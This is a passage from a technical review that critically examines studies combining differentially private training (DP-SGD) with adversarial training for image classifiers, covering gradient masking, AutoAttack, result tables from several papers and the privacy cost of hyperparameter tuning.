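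Gradient masking would also weaken DP-Adv's training, because the attack inside its training loop relies on the same pixel gradients. If those gradients are useless, the network trains on images that are barely adversarial. A test with PGD would then fail to reveal the problem, because PGD uses those gradients too.

### A figure that is not about membership inference

Cresswell later cites the 19.1% and 95.3% differently, writing that Boenisch and colleagues found examples where DP-SGD raised "MIA" success from 19% to 95%. Cresswell had earlier defined MIA as a membership inference attack. Under that definition, the claim would mean that private training made it far easier to tell who was in the training set.

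Boenisch and colleagues ran no membership inference attacks. The figures match the Boundary Attack results for the custom network, where they give the share of test images for which an altered version could fool the network. Reading them as membership inference results would also conflict with the privacy guarantee. A rough calculation from the noise multiplier, batch size and number of steps gives an ε near 1. At that ε, a membership attack can be right at most about three quarters of the time when half of the candidates are members.

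Cresswell uses the figures to argue that DP-SGD reduces robustness. They are relevant to that argument once the label is corrected, but they overstate the usual effect because the 95% comes from a network trained to demonstrate masking. With σ = 1.3 and C = 1, the rise was from 19.1% to 21.6%.

### AutoAttack and what a credible test would include

Researchers now usually guard against masking with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks introduced by Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four:

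- APGD-CE is PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself. It starts at 2γ and halves at set checkpoints if too few steps have raised the loss or progress has stalled. It then resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD-DLR uses the same steps with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB searches for the smallest alteration that changes the prediction.
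- Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs the class scores but no gradients.

The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss avoids the problem in the linear example. In its basic form, it divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, then negates the result. If the first class is correct, scores of 300, 100 and 50 give −0.8 (−200/250), and scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 give the same value, so inflating the scores no longer hides the direction to the decision boundary. The version that targets a particular class needs at least four classes. The hospital's network has only two, collapsed lung or not, so it would need a different loss.

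Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences without random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten points. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.5% accuracy under APGD-CE but only 35.8% under Square Attack and zero under APGD-DLR. The adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues had 44.0% robust accuracy, only three points below the reported figure.

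*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still describes as the de facto standard. AutoAttack's weakness is that it tests one attack size at a time, so a failed attack can be mistaken for robustness. Croce and Hein call it a minimum test, and *RobustBench* invites attacks tailored to a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack's results look too good.

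Attack tests on a private network should first add a fair comparison with an ordinary network, trained without DP-SGD. Xu and Chen report that PGD with γ = 4/255 reduced a DP-SGD network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 3%, but they give no result for an ordinary network. Ordinary networks often lose most of their accuracy at that perturbation size too, so the 3% can't be attributed to private training. The two networks should have the same design, and the tester should tune the learning rate and clipping norm equally carefully for both.

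In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a long checklist for attacks. They advise against relying only on FGSM or on the attack used in training. Doubling the number of steps should not change the result, and γ should be raised until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. They also recommend a gradient-free attack, an attack that uses only the predicted labels, and a transfer attack, which uses inputs altered to fool a similar network. For a DP-SGD model, the obvious choice is a network of the same design trained without DP-SGD.

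The tester should then combine the results image by image. If two attacks each fool a network on 40% of images, robust accuracy could be 60% if they fool it on the same images, or as low as 20% if they fool it on different ones. Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence could still pass every item, so the tester has to work out why an attack might be failing and build a better one. For DP-SGD, that could mean shrinking the class scores before computing gradients. DP-SGD adds noise only during training, so the tester doesn't have to account for randomness in the finished network's answers.

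None of these four studies of DP-SGD ran the full AutoAttack. Tursynbek et al., Xu and Chen, and Bu and Zhang used only gradient-based attacks, which in Bu and Zhang's case included APGD. Boenisch et al. used the widest range of attacks, but only on handwritten digits.

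## Experiments on networks trained from scratch with both methods

At least three groups have trained networks from scratch (without pretraining) with both methods and then attacked them. In all three studies, adding DP-SGD to adversarial training lowered both natural and robust accuracy. Oddly, natural accuracy fell most in the study with by far the weakest privacy guarantee.

### The three studies

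Hayes and colleagues trained a three-layer network on MNIST in four ways: with ordinary training, adversarial training, DP-SGD, and both methods combined. Adversarial training used PGD with 40 steps and γ = 0.3, and DP-SGD used C = 1 and ε = 3.8. They did the same on CIFAR-10 with a six-layer network, 20 PGD steps, γ = 8/255, C = 0.1 and ε = 8. They then attacked every network with 100 steps of PGD at a range of perturbation sizes, up to 0.5 on MNIST and 32/255 on CIFAR-10.

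Thakkar and colleagues tested DP-Adv on the same small four-layer networks they used in their membership tests. They chose settings for DP-SGD and for adversarial training separately, then combined the two sets for DP-Adv.

Luo and Li trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They added DP-SGD with σ = 0.05 and C = 10 to PGD training. They trained each network on only about 30,000 images because they also used these networks for their membership tests. Their figures are averages over ten networks.

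In the table, pairs of figures are natural and robust accuracy in per cent, and a dash means that the study gives no figure.

| Study | Data and network | ε | Attack size γ | DP-SGD alone, natural | Adversarial training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | MNIST, 3 layers | 3.8 | 0.3 in training | 96.10 | 99.20 / – | 94.43 / – |
| Thakkar and colleagues | MNIST, 4 layers | 1 | 0.25 | 94.67 | 99.11 / 94.59 | 94.7 / 73.15 |
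| Thakkar and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST, 4 layers | 1 | 0.15 | 81.85 | 85.72 / 76.71 | 72.5 / 46.99 |
| Thakkar and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 3 | 8/255 | 54.62 | 65.97 / 33.69 | 43.08 / 24.37 |
| Luo and Li | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | over 300 | – | – | 81.34 / 35.96 | 38.64 / 23.94 |
| Luo and Li | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | over 300 | – | 54.13 | 50.87 / 15.78 | 31.27 / 13.19 |

Hayes and colleagues report robust accuracy only as curves, which is also why their CIFAR-10 networks are missing here. The ε for Luo and Li is an estimate, explained below.

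### How much accuracy the combination loses

On MNIST, the network that Hayes and colleagues trained with neither method had a natural accuracy of 99.03%, misclassifying 97 of the 10,000 test digits. Adversarial training alone reduced the errors to 80, DP-SGD alone raised them to 390, and the two together raised them to 557. Adversarial training therefore removed 17 errors without DP-SGD but added 167 with it.

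That looks like a small interaction between the two methods, but Thakkar and colleagues didn't find one. Their MNIST network had the same natural accuracy with DP-Adv as with DP-SGD alone, despite a stricter privacy budget. Neither study reports how much its results vary between training runs, so a difference of one or two points on MNIST is weak evidence of an interaction.

On harder images, Thakkar and colleagues found that adding adversarial training to DP-SGD reduced natural accuracy by about 9 points on Fashion-MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10. A hospital that had already accepted the accuracy of a private network would have to accept this further loss on unaltered X-rays.

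Adding DP-SGD to adversarial training also lowered robust accuracy, by 21 points on MNIST, 30 on Fashion-MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10. Thakkar and colleagues attribute the drop to clipping and noise, which limit how much the network learns from each step.

Robust accuracy seems to fall for a different reason on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A network can lose robust accuracy because it classifies fewer clean images correctly, or because the attack succeeds more often on those it does classify correctly. Dividing robust accuracy by natural accuracy roughly estimates the share of correctly classified images that withstand the attack. When Thakkar and colleagues added DP-SGD, that share fell from 95% to 77% on MNIST and from 89% to 65% on Fashion-MNIST, but rose from 51% to 57% on CIFAR-10. It also rose in both of Luo and Li's experiments. On CIFAR-100, they found that natural accuracy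 fell by almost 20 points and robust accuracy by less than 3.

This suggests that on CIFAR-10 the main problem is learning to classify the images at all under clipping and noise, and that general improvements to private training would recover some of the lost robustness. It doesn't mean that privacy noise protected the images, because a weaker network probably recognises mainly the easy ones, which tend to be harder to attack.

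### What adversarial training gains under privacy

Neither Thakkar and colleagues nor Luo and Li give the robust accuracy of a network trained with DP-SGD alone, so readers can't tell from their results how much adversarial training improves it. Only Hayes and colleagues attacked all four versions of the same network.

They report that, for both kinds of training, the private network's curve of accuracy against attack size looks like a shifted copy of the non-private network's. They then measured the gain from adversarial training at each attack size by subtracting the accuracy of the network trained without adversarial examples from that of the network trained with them. This gain was slightly smaller with privacy than without on MNIST, and the difference was larger on CIFAR-10. They conclude that learning to be both private and robust is harder, and that the difficulty grows with the dimension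 of the data.

Part of this result follows from how they measure the gain. If an attack fools a network without adversarial training on almost every image, the gain can't be much more than the natural accuracy of the adversarially trained network. PGD with γ = 0.3 was that strong in the MNIST tests by Tursynbek and colleagues, where it left both networks with at most 1% accuracy. For Hayes and colleagues, the adversarially trained network's natural accuracy was about 99% without privacy and 94% with it, so we'd expect a slightly smaller gain with privacy even if privacy didn't affect robustness on the images that the network gets right.

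The same ceiling could explain the larger difference on CIFAR-10, where private training lowers natural accuracy far more. In Thakkar and colleagues' experiments, the ceiling would be 66 points without privacy and 43 with it. The explanation from dimension is also hard to test because the two datasets differ in so many other ways. CIFAR-10 images have more pixel values than MNIST digits (3,072 against 784), but they are also harder to classify, and the two experiments used different networks, clipping norms and privacy budgets. DP-SGD also adds noise to a network's parameters rather than its inputs, so the number of pixels isn't obviously the relevant dimension.

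Comparing different studies gives a rough estimate of the gain from adversarial training. Tursynbek and colleagues' private MNIST network, trained without it, scored 4.4% at γ = 0.2. Thakkar and colleagues' DP-Adv network scored 73.15% under a larger attack, γ = 0.25, and with a smaller ε. The networks differ, but a gap of almost 70 points is too large to come from differences in design alone. Adversarial training therefore still works on MNIST under DP-SGD, though less well than it does without DP-SGD.

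On CIFAR-10 the gain is much smaller. Xu and Chen's DP-SGD network kept 3% accuracy at γ = 4/255, and DP-Adv kept 24.37% at γ = 8/255. A network that gave every image the same label would score 10% under any attack, so the DP-SGD network did worse than this baseline and DP-Adv learned only a little robustness.

### A large loss with almost no privacy

Luo and Li found that DP-SGD cut the natural accuracy of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 81.34% to 38.64%. They conclude that directly combining the two methods "is not a viable approach".

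Their network was hardly private, which weakens this verdict. With C = 10 and σ = 0.05, the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a gradient clipped to length 10 is 20 times as large as the noise in its own direction. (With σ = 4, as in the example from Abadi and colleagues, it is a quarter as large.) An attacker who knew the other gradients in the batch could tell immediately whether a given patient's gradient was included. For δ = 0.00001, a single step that uses an image already gives an ε of about 285, and training uses every image many times. *Beyond Trade-offs* (2025), a study of federated learning (in which several parties train one model without pooling their data), reports an ε above 300 on CIFAR-10 even with larger noise multipliers of 0.1 and 0.2.

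The network may have done so badly partly because of its size. Noise too weak to protect any patient can still slow the training of a very large network, because the privacy guarantee depends only on the noise in the direction of the patient's gradient, while training is affected by the noise in every direction. ResNet-50 has about 23.5 million parameters, so the whole noise vector has a length of about 2,400. Luo and Li don't report the batch size or the typical length of a gradient, but if a batch held 128 images and each gradient had length 2, the sum of the gradients would have length 256 even if they all pointed the same way. DP-SGD scales the noise to the clipping norm C whether or not the gradients are that long, so a clipping norm of 10 would make the noise five times larger than these gradients require.

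Another possible reason is batch normalization. ResNet-50 normally relies on it, but Opacus, which Luo and Li used, doesn't support it in private training. They would have had to replace those layers in the private network, and if the other networks kept them, some of the lost accuracy comes from this difference rather than from noise.

Their own results on CIFAR-100 also suggest that the way they set up DP-SGD caused most of the loss in accuracy. With the same σ and C but no adversarial training, DP-SGD lowered natural accuracy from 70.14% to 54.13%, a loss of 16 points. With adversarial training, the loss was just under 20 points.

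Thakkar and colleagues trained a small network with enough noise for ε = 3, and it scored 43.08% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 24.37% under attack. Luo and Li's much larger network had almost no privacy and did slightly worse on both. The attacks may differ, but if privacy noise made the combination fail, we would expect Luo and Li's network to do better. A poor choice of network and settings seems a more likely cause.

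Luo and Li instead blame the sharp minima that Hayes and colleagues described. But in that analysis, *small* clipping norms make minima sharper, and a clipping norm of 10 is large.

In their paper's abstract, natural accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls from 50.87% to 20.35%, but in the results table it falls to 31.27%. The table's figure is probably more reliable, since it comes with a spread over ten networks (0.26 points). For CIFAR-10, the introduction gives 38.46% and the table gives 38.64%, presumably because of a typing error.

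### DeMem, the proposed alternative

Luo and Li want to protect only the images at risk, which they identify with a memorisation score. The score is the probability that a network classifies an image correctly if it trained on that image, minus the probability if it didn't. If networks classify an unusual photograph correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.75.

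On CIFAR-100, they found that DP-SGD reduced leakage for images at every score, but much of the lost accuracy came from low-scoring images. They take this as a sign that differential privacy sacrifices accuracy on typical images that had little risk of leaking. However, the pattern follows partly from how the score is defined. A network rarely classifies a high-scoring image correctly unless it trained on that image, so there is little test accuracy to lose on these images.

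Calculating memorisation scores exactly is impractical, and Luo and Li took theirs from earlier researchers who had trained 4,000 networks. DeMem uses each image's loss as a substitute. The rank correlation between loss and memorisation score was 0.78 on test images but 0.50, which is moderate at best, on the training images that DeMem uses.

For a batch of N images with losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_N and an average loss ℓ̄, DeMem minimises

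L(θ) + λ · (1/N) · Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)²,

where L is the usual adversarial training loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take a batch of four images with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. The average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.655, so with λ = 0.2 the penalty adds 0.13.

If L is the average loss, differentiating the formula shows that the penalty multiplies each image's gradient by 1 + 2λ(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄). In the example, that is 1.56 for the difficult image and about 0.8 for each easy one. The penalty therefore pushes the network to fit the difficult image more closely and keeps the losses of easy images from dropping far below the average. This is hard to reconcile with Luo and Li's description of it as limiting how well the network remembers high-risk images. The weaker fit to easy images may explain why membership inference found fewer members in networks trained with DeMem, since such attacks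 use unusually low losses to identify members.

DeMem reduces accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, it lowered accuracy from 81.34% to 80.10% on unaltered images and from 35.96% to 35.03% under attack. With TRADES, accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same and accuracy under attack fell from 44.36% to 42.86%. The largest loss was on CIFAR-100 with TRADES, where accuracy under attack fell from 18.93% to 16.77%.

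These figures look very good compared with the collapse under DP-SGD. But DeMem has no differential privacy guarantee, so it doesn't replace DP-SGD for a hospital that has to guarantee its patients' privacy. The comparison with DP-SGD at σ = 0.05 isn't very informative either, because that network also had no meaningful guarantee. A fair test would compare the two methods at equal measured leakage.

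### Why the figures are hard to compare

The studies used different attack sizes and numbers of steps, and Luo and Li don't state the attack size behind their main results. Luo and Li also used a smaller training set, which lowers their accuracy independently of privacy.

The networks are mostly small, and adversarial training needs capacity. Without privacy, Thakkar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 33.69% at γ = 8/255, while Mądry and colleagues' larger network reached 45.8% at the same perturbation size. A fall of 9 points from a weak starting point is little evidence of how far a strong network would fall. But a larger network gets more noise in total, so the hospital can't simply choose a bigger one.

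None of the three groups seems to have tuned the combination much. Thakkar and colleagues reused settings chosen for each method alone, although the best learning rate for DP-SGD may differ when the images are altered. They don't report the clipping norm or the batch size.

Even Thakkar and colleagues' DP-SGD baselines leave room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, they got 54.62% with three times the privacy budget of a 56.4% result at ε = 1 cited in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026). That result came from carefully tuned DP-SGD, which trained a wide residual network from scratch with large batches and augmentation multiplicity. On Fashion-MNIST, *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) reports 86.82% at ε = 1.36, using a network with two convolutional layers and settings from an Opacus tutorial.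 This is 5 points above Thakkar and colleagues' result at ε = 1, and the slightly looser budget is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

No study ran the full AutoAttack on a network trained with both methods, and PGD alone can overstate robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained without privacy scored 51.31% against 50 steps of PGD but only 42.43% against AutoAttack, both at 8/255. This difference is about as large as the drop that Thakkar and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 when they added DP-SGD. If private training makes gradient masking more likely, PGD will overstate the robustness of the combined networks more than that of the others, and privacy reduces robustness by more than the table shows.

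### Recent work on combining defences

*Amulet* (2025), a Python library for measuring how defences affect other risks, can't yet fill these gaps because it doesn't support combining two defences that both act during training. The paper gives adversarial training with DP-SGD as an example of such a combination.

Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, tested more than 700 combinations of defences on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network. They report that privacy and robustness defences conflict, meaning that some performance measure worsened by more than a set threshold, starting at 2%. But their system applies defences one after another, pairing adversarial training with a privacy tool applied at deployment, and DP-SGD with an autoencoder added after training. Neither pair is DP-Adv, though Sharma and colleagues treat their result as confirming that of Hayes and colleagues.

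Their privacy budget was ε = 50, which guarantees practically no privacy. Even that guarantee may not hold, because in one place they describe batch normalization layers that normalise over the current batch, which would break the privacy proof, though in another they list the network as having no such layers.

Duddu and colleagues did not test adversarial training with DP-SGD, or nine other pairs in which both defences act during training. Their rule for predicting conflicts without training any models predicts that these two will conflict. The rule assumes that a defence that changes the whole model will overwrite the effects of any earlier defence. That makes sense if someone trains a network adversarially and then fine-tunes it with DP-SGD. In DP-Adv, however, both methods act in every step, so neither comes after the other.

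## Experiments on pretrained features with both methods

Clipping and noise hinder every training step, which makes it hard for a network trained from scratch to learn to recognise images. Starting from a network pretrained on public images avoids most of this difficulty, because the private images are then needed only to adapt it to the new task. Bu and Zhang tried this with and without adversarial training and reported far better results than any from networks trained from scratch, but there are good reasons to doubt that their attacks altered the images at all. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, their best private network kept 53.61% accuracy at γ = 8/255, while Thakkar and colleagues' DP-Adv network kept 24.37% at ε = 3.

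### A private last layer on public features

Bu and Zhang started from SimCLRv2, a network pretrained without labels on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its content. They froze this network and trained only a linear last layer on CIFAR-10, using DP-SGD with batches of 1,024 images and δ = 0.00001. The frozen network adds nothing to the privacy budget because it was not trained on the private images. Tramèr and Boneh devised this setup in 2020 to get high natural accuracy from private training.

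Bu and Zhang trained the last layer in three ways:

- **Accurate:** ordinary training with Tramèr and Boneh's settings, which give high natural accuracy.
- **Robust:** ordinary training with the clipping norm C and learning rate η that gave the best robust accuracy at γ = 2/255 in a grid search.
- **Adversarial:** adversarial training at γ = 2/255, with C = 0.0625 and a search over η.

Neither C nor η changes the ε of a single run. The table gives percentage accuracy under 20-step PGD with an l∞ limit. The private networks have ε = 2.

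| Attack size γ | Private, adversarial | Private, robust | Private, accurate | Non-private, adversarial | Non-private, robust | Non-private, accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.46 | 89.69 | 92.87 | 93.42 | 94.29 | 94.55 |
| 2/255 | 83.83 | 81.05 | 33.21 | 89.07 | 79.79 | 59.56 |
| 4/255 | 75.56 | 68.85 | 0.16 | 83.07 | 53.56 | 15.99 |
| 8/255 | 53.61 | 39.63 | 0.00 | 66.99 | 8.14 | 0.00 |

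Taken at face value, the figures show that adversarial training improves a private network's accuracy by about 3 points at 2/255, 7 at 4/255 and 14 at 8/255, compared with ordinary private training tuned for robustness. Natural accuracy also rises slightly, whereas it fell by about 12 points when Thakkar and colleagues added adversarial training to DP-SGD on CIFAR-10. Loosening the privacy budget to ε = 8 raises the adversarially trained network's accuracy at 4/255 only from 75.56% to 78.62%, still below the 83.07% of its non-private counterpart.

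Tuning affects robustness far more than any of this. Two private networks with the same ε and almost the same natural accuracy have robust accuracies of 68.85% and 0.16% at a perturbation size of 4/255.

Adversarial training hardly helps the private network under l2 attacks. Here Bu and Zhang did both the adversarial training and the tuning at γ = 0.25.

| Attack size γ (l2) | Private, adversarial | Private, robust | Non-private, adversarial | Non-private, robust |
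|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.07 | 89.69 | 93.88 | 94.29 |
| 0.25 | 82.69 | 82.12 | 85.20 | 82.91 |
| 0.5 | 70.54 | 71.99 | 71.22 | 63.32 |
| 1.0 | 38.57 | 46.30 | 39.74 | 33.34 |

Against attacks of size 0.5 and above, ordinary private training even does better than adversarial training with or without privacy. This may be because of the settings used. The product of η and C was four times as large in the private adversarial run as in the ordinary private run, so each step added four times as much noise to the weights. Those settings were best for attacks of size 0.25 but may have been poor for larger ones.

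### How the clipping norm and learning rate affect robustness

When DP-SGD clips every gradient, the learning rate η and clipping threshold C affect the updates only through their product, ηC. Bu and Zhang show the product's effect most clearly in a test where they rescaled every gradient to length 1, which leaves η in place of the product. They trained the last layer at ε = 2 with eight learning rates, six of which appear here.

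| Learning rate η | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 (l∞) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 84.36% | 75.45% |
| 1/64 | 89.45% | 81.03% |
| 1/16 | 91.76% | 78.87% |
| 1/8 | 92.50% | 72.77% |
| 1/4 | 92.54% | 58.29% |
| 1/2 | 92.70% | 26.97% |

Going from 1/8 to 1/2 raises natural accuracy by 0.2 points but lowers robust accuracy by 46 points. Choosing by natural accuracy alone would select the least robust of the eight networks.

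Noise in the weights probably explains much of the drop. Once the last layer has learned to separate the classes, larger steps add little useful signal, but the noise keeps growing in proportion to ηC. The results at other privacy budgets fit this explanation. With the accurate settings, where ηC is 0.4, robust accuracy at 4/255 rises from 0.16% at ε = 2 to 28.09% at ε = 8, because a looser budget needs less noise. With the robust settings, it rises only from 68.85% to 71.08%.

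A smaller learning rate also helps without privacy, so noise can't be the whole explanation. In a similar sweep of non-private training, accuracy at 2/255 rose from 55.87% with η = 1/2 to 79.57% with η = 1/16.

Bu and Zhang recommend small clipping norms and large learning rates. This advice is easy to misread, because the product ηC is much smaller for their robust networks than for their accurate ones. For the robust network at ε = 2, their appendix lists η = 4 and C = 0.0625 in the l∞ test. That product is 0.25, but a rate of 1/4 in the sweep gave only 58.29% at 2/255, whereas the network scored 81.05%. For the l2 test, the appendix lists η = 0.0625 and C = 0.25 for what seems to be the same network, with the same natural accuracy. That product is 1/64, which matches the sweep almost exactly, so the first pair is probably a mistake and would produce a much weaker network.

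A small C may also not be right for harder tasks. In *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained networks privately with many combinations of C, batch size and learning rate. In the version of the optimiser they used, C doesn't affect the size of the noise in each step, so it mainly determines how much influence each example has. A very small C gives every example the same influence, while a larger C lets difficult examples, which tend to have long gradients, count for more. Small values worked best with strong pretrained networks and loose privacy budgets, and larger ones with weaker networks or tight budgets.

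CIFAR-10 with SimCLRv2 features is an easy case by this standard, and a hospital with few X-rays and a strict privacy budget may face a harder one. Rehn and colleagues measured only natural accuracy, so we don't know which C would be best under attack.

### Did the attacks alter the photographs?

Bu and Zhang also attacked their robust networks with FGSM, with BIM (the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD that starts from the unaltered image) and with APGD. At γ = 4/255, the results were:

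| Network | FGSM | BIM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, ε = 2 | 69.73% | 68.85% | 68.85% | 68.85% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 71.88% | 71.08% | 71.08% | 71.06% |
| Non-private | 56.24% | 53.56% | 53.56% | 53.56% |

Bu and Zhang take this as evidence that private networks resist attacks in general. But the attacks' results are suspiciously similar for a deep network. Single-step FGSM lowers accuracy almost as much as 20 steps of PGD, and three different attacks leave the same accuracy to two decimal places. Attacks on a *linear* classifier should behave this way, since its gradient hardly changes as the input moves.

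The accuracies are also too high. SimCLRv2 had no adversarial training, and Bu and Zhang cite an ImageNet network whose accuracy falls from 76% to zero at 4/255. Yet they report that a linear layer trained adversarially on SimCLRv2 features, without privacy, keeps 66.99% at 8/255. For comparison, they list a 50-layer network with adversarial training in every layer, which keeps 53.49%. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2024) found that adversarial fine-tuning works well only if the pretrained network is itself adversarially robust.

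The attacks most likely altered the features that enter the last layer rather than the photographs. The paper defines an attack as a change to the classifier's input, which could mean either. Its PGD step size of 0.1 also suggests that the attacks altered the features. Each step is more than six times as large as the limit of 4/255, so on a deep network PGD would keep jumping between extremes. This does no harm on a linear layer, because the worst alteration is always an extreme one.

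The difference matters because a barely visible change to the pixels can change the features by much more than 4/255. The doctor who wants a false diagnosis alters the X-ray, and the public network amplifies the alteration before the private layer receives it. If Bu and Zhang attacked the features, we can learn from their figures how privacy noise affects a linear classifier, but almost nothing about how the whole network would respond to an altered image.

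This also affects whether APGD is enough to rule out gradient masking. For a linear layer under an l∞ limit on the features, nobody needs an attack. If h is the feature vector, z_k the score of class k and w_k its weights, the prediction y withstands every alteration of size γ exactly when

z_y − z_k > γ · ‖w_y − w_k‖₁ for every other class k,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. This condition uses no gradients, so masking can't affect it. It would take a few lines of code to check whether it reproduces the 68.85%.

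APGD alone isn't enough to test robustness to pixel attacks, because it can fail for the same reasons as PGD. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) used the full AutoAttack on fine-tuned networks. Bu and Zhang ran neither a gradient-free attack nor a transfer attack. A transfer attack would be especially relevant because anyone can download the public part of the network and use it to design adversarial perturbations.

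### Networks with private training in every layer

Bu and Zhang got much less encouraging results when they trained whole networks. They took two networks pretrained on ImageNet, an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) and a small vision transformer, and trained them to detect smiles in CelebA, a public collection of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. They used no adversarial training and didn't search carefully for robust settings.

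| Network | Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 (l∞ PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Private, ε = 2 | 80.10% | 1.26% |
| ResNet-18 | Private, ε = 8 | 88.48% | 1.03% |
| ResNet-18 | Non-private | 91.91% | 1.19% |
| Transformer | Private, ε = 2 | 92.30% | 1.42% |
| Transformer | Private, ε = 8 | 92.09% | 10.35% |
| Transformer | Non-private | 92.87% | 0.08% |

With two classes, random guessing would give 50% accuracy. At 4/255 every network scores 0.01% or less. We can't tell whether private or non-private training is better from networks that fail on nearly every image, although Bu and Zhang conclude that the private networks are almost as robust as the non-private ones, if not more so. The ResNets scored between 23% and 29% under FGSM, so a single step was far weaker than PGD here, as we'd expect when the attack has to go through a deep network.

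The ResNets do differ under a weaker attack. Under l2 PGD with γ = 0.25, accuracy was 47.02% at ε = 2, 57.40% at ε = 8 and 66.89% without privacy. The network trained at ε = 2 is 20 points behind the non-private one under this attack and 12 points behind in natural accuracy, so it is worse at recognising smiles and also loses more accuracy when attacked.

The best evidence for Bu and Zhang's position comes from Fashion-MNIST, where they trained a small convolutional network from scratch with settings that Tramèr and Boneh had chosen for natural accuracy. At ε = 2, the private network was about 4 points less accurate than the non-private one on clean images (85.95% against 89.75%). But it was more accurate under APGD at 4/255 (67.13% against 53.41%) and under l2 PGD at 0.5 (46.09% against 25.21%). Gradient masking in the private network doesn't seem to explain this advantage, because replacing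 PGD with APGD at 4/255 lowered the non-private network's accuracy by 11 points and the private one's by less than 3.

On MNIST, whether the private network was more robust than the non-private one depended on the attack and the privacy budget. Under an l∞ attack with γ = 16/255, the private network was less accurate at ε = 2 (77.67% against 82.06%) but more accurate at ε = 8 (85.82%). Under an l2 attack of size 2, it was more accurate at both budgets. Tursynbek and colleagues found that private training made an MNIST network easier to fool, but they used l∞ attacks of 0.1 and above, and 16/255 is only about 0.06. Their results therefore conflict less with Bu and Zhang's than the papers' titles suggest. Three years after Bu and Zhang's final version, Torp and colleagues still listed the two findings side by side in their review of earlier work.

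### Whether privacy makes the difference

Bu and Zhang report in their abstract that the private network beats the non-private one by 16 points at 4/255, though the figure in their table is 15.3. The baseline is ordinary non-private training tuned for robustness at 2/255, where the private network leads by only 1.3 points. The non-private network with adversarial training beats every private network at every attack size in the l∞ test. On clean images, only one private network, trained for natural accuracy at ε = 8, does better than it (93.64% against 93.42%).

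The comparison is also uneven. Without privacy, every learning rate that Bu and Zhang tried gave at least 93.8% natural accuracy, while with privacy the accuracy ranged from 84% to 93%. So they never tested a non-private network that traded 5 points of natural accuracy for robustness, although smaller steps or a penalty on large weights could probably have produced one.

In most of these experiments, robust accuracy rises as ε rises and the noise shrinks, the opposite of what we would expect if privacy noise made networks robust. Clipping or slower learning is therefore a more plausible cause of the robustness, and training a network with clipping but no noise would test this. Bu and Zhang tried that only on artificial two-class data, where classifiers trained this way were sometimes more robust than ordinary ones. In Boenisch and colleagues' tests on MNIST, clipping alone made little difference.

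Bu and Zhang also claim that private networks are Pareto optimal, meaning that no naturally trained network beats them on both natural and robust accuracy. Their evidence is that, among the networks they plot at different stages of training, no non-private one beats *all* the private ones on both measures. This test is too weak, because each private network could still lose to a different non-private one. For example, if two private networks have natural and robust accuracies of (90, 60) and (85, 70), non-private networks at (91, 61) and (86, 71) would each beat one of them on both measures, but neither would beat both private networks.

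### The privacy cost of tuning for robustness

The reported ε = 2 covers one training run with settings fixed in advance. Bu and Zhang chose the settings by comparing many runs, and that choice can also reveal information about the data. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) shows this with a simple classifier trained on 40 points. Adding eight outliers changed which value of one setting worked best, so someone who knew the chosen value could infer whether the outliers were in the data.

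Choosing by robust accuracy uses no more of the privacy budget than choosing by natural accuracy. For eight runs at ε = 2, the simple bound is ε = 16. Papernot and Steinke prove a much tighter bound for a trainer who draws the number of runs at random, uses random settings for each and releases only the best network. With a suitable distribution and δ = 0, the bound for the whole search is 2ε, or 4 in this case. For methods with δ > 0, such as DP-SGD, they give bounds that grow at most logarithmically with the expected number of runs. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) finds that the general bound isn't tight for DP-SGD, so the actual privacy loss may be lower.

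Another approach is to train only once. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) aims to remove the search for a learning rate. But a method that optimizes performance on ordinary images could easily select a rate at which robustness has collapsed, as the sweep on CIFAR-10 shows.

The small learning rates that favour robustness may also improve measured privacy. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that higher learning rates can weaken it even when ε stays the same.

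### How far public pretraining helps

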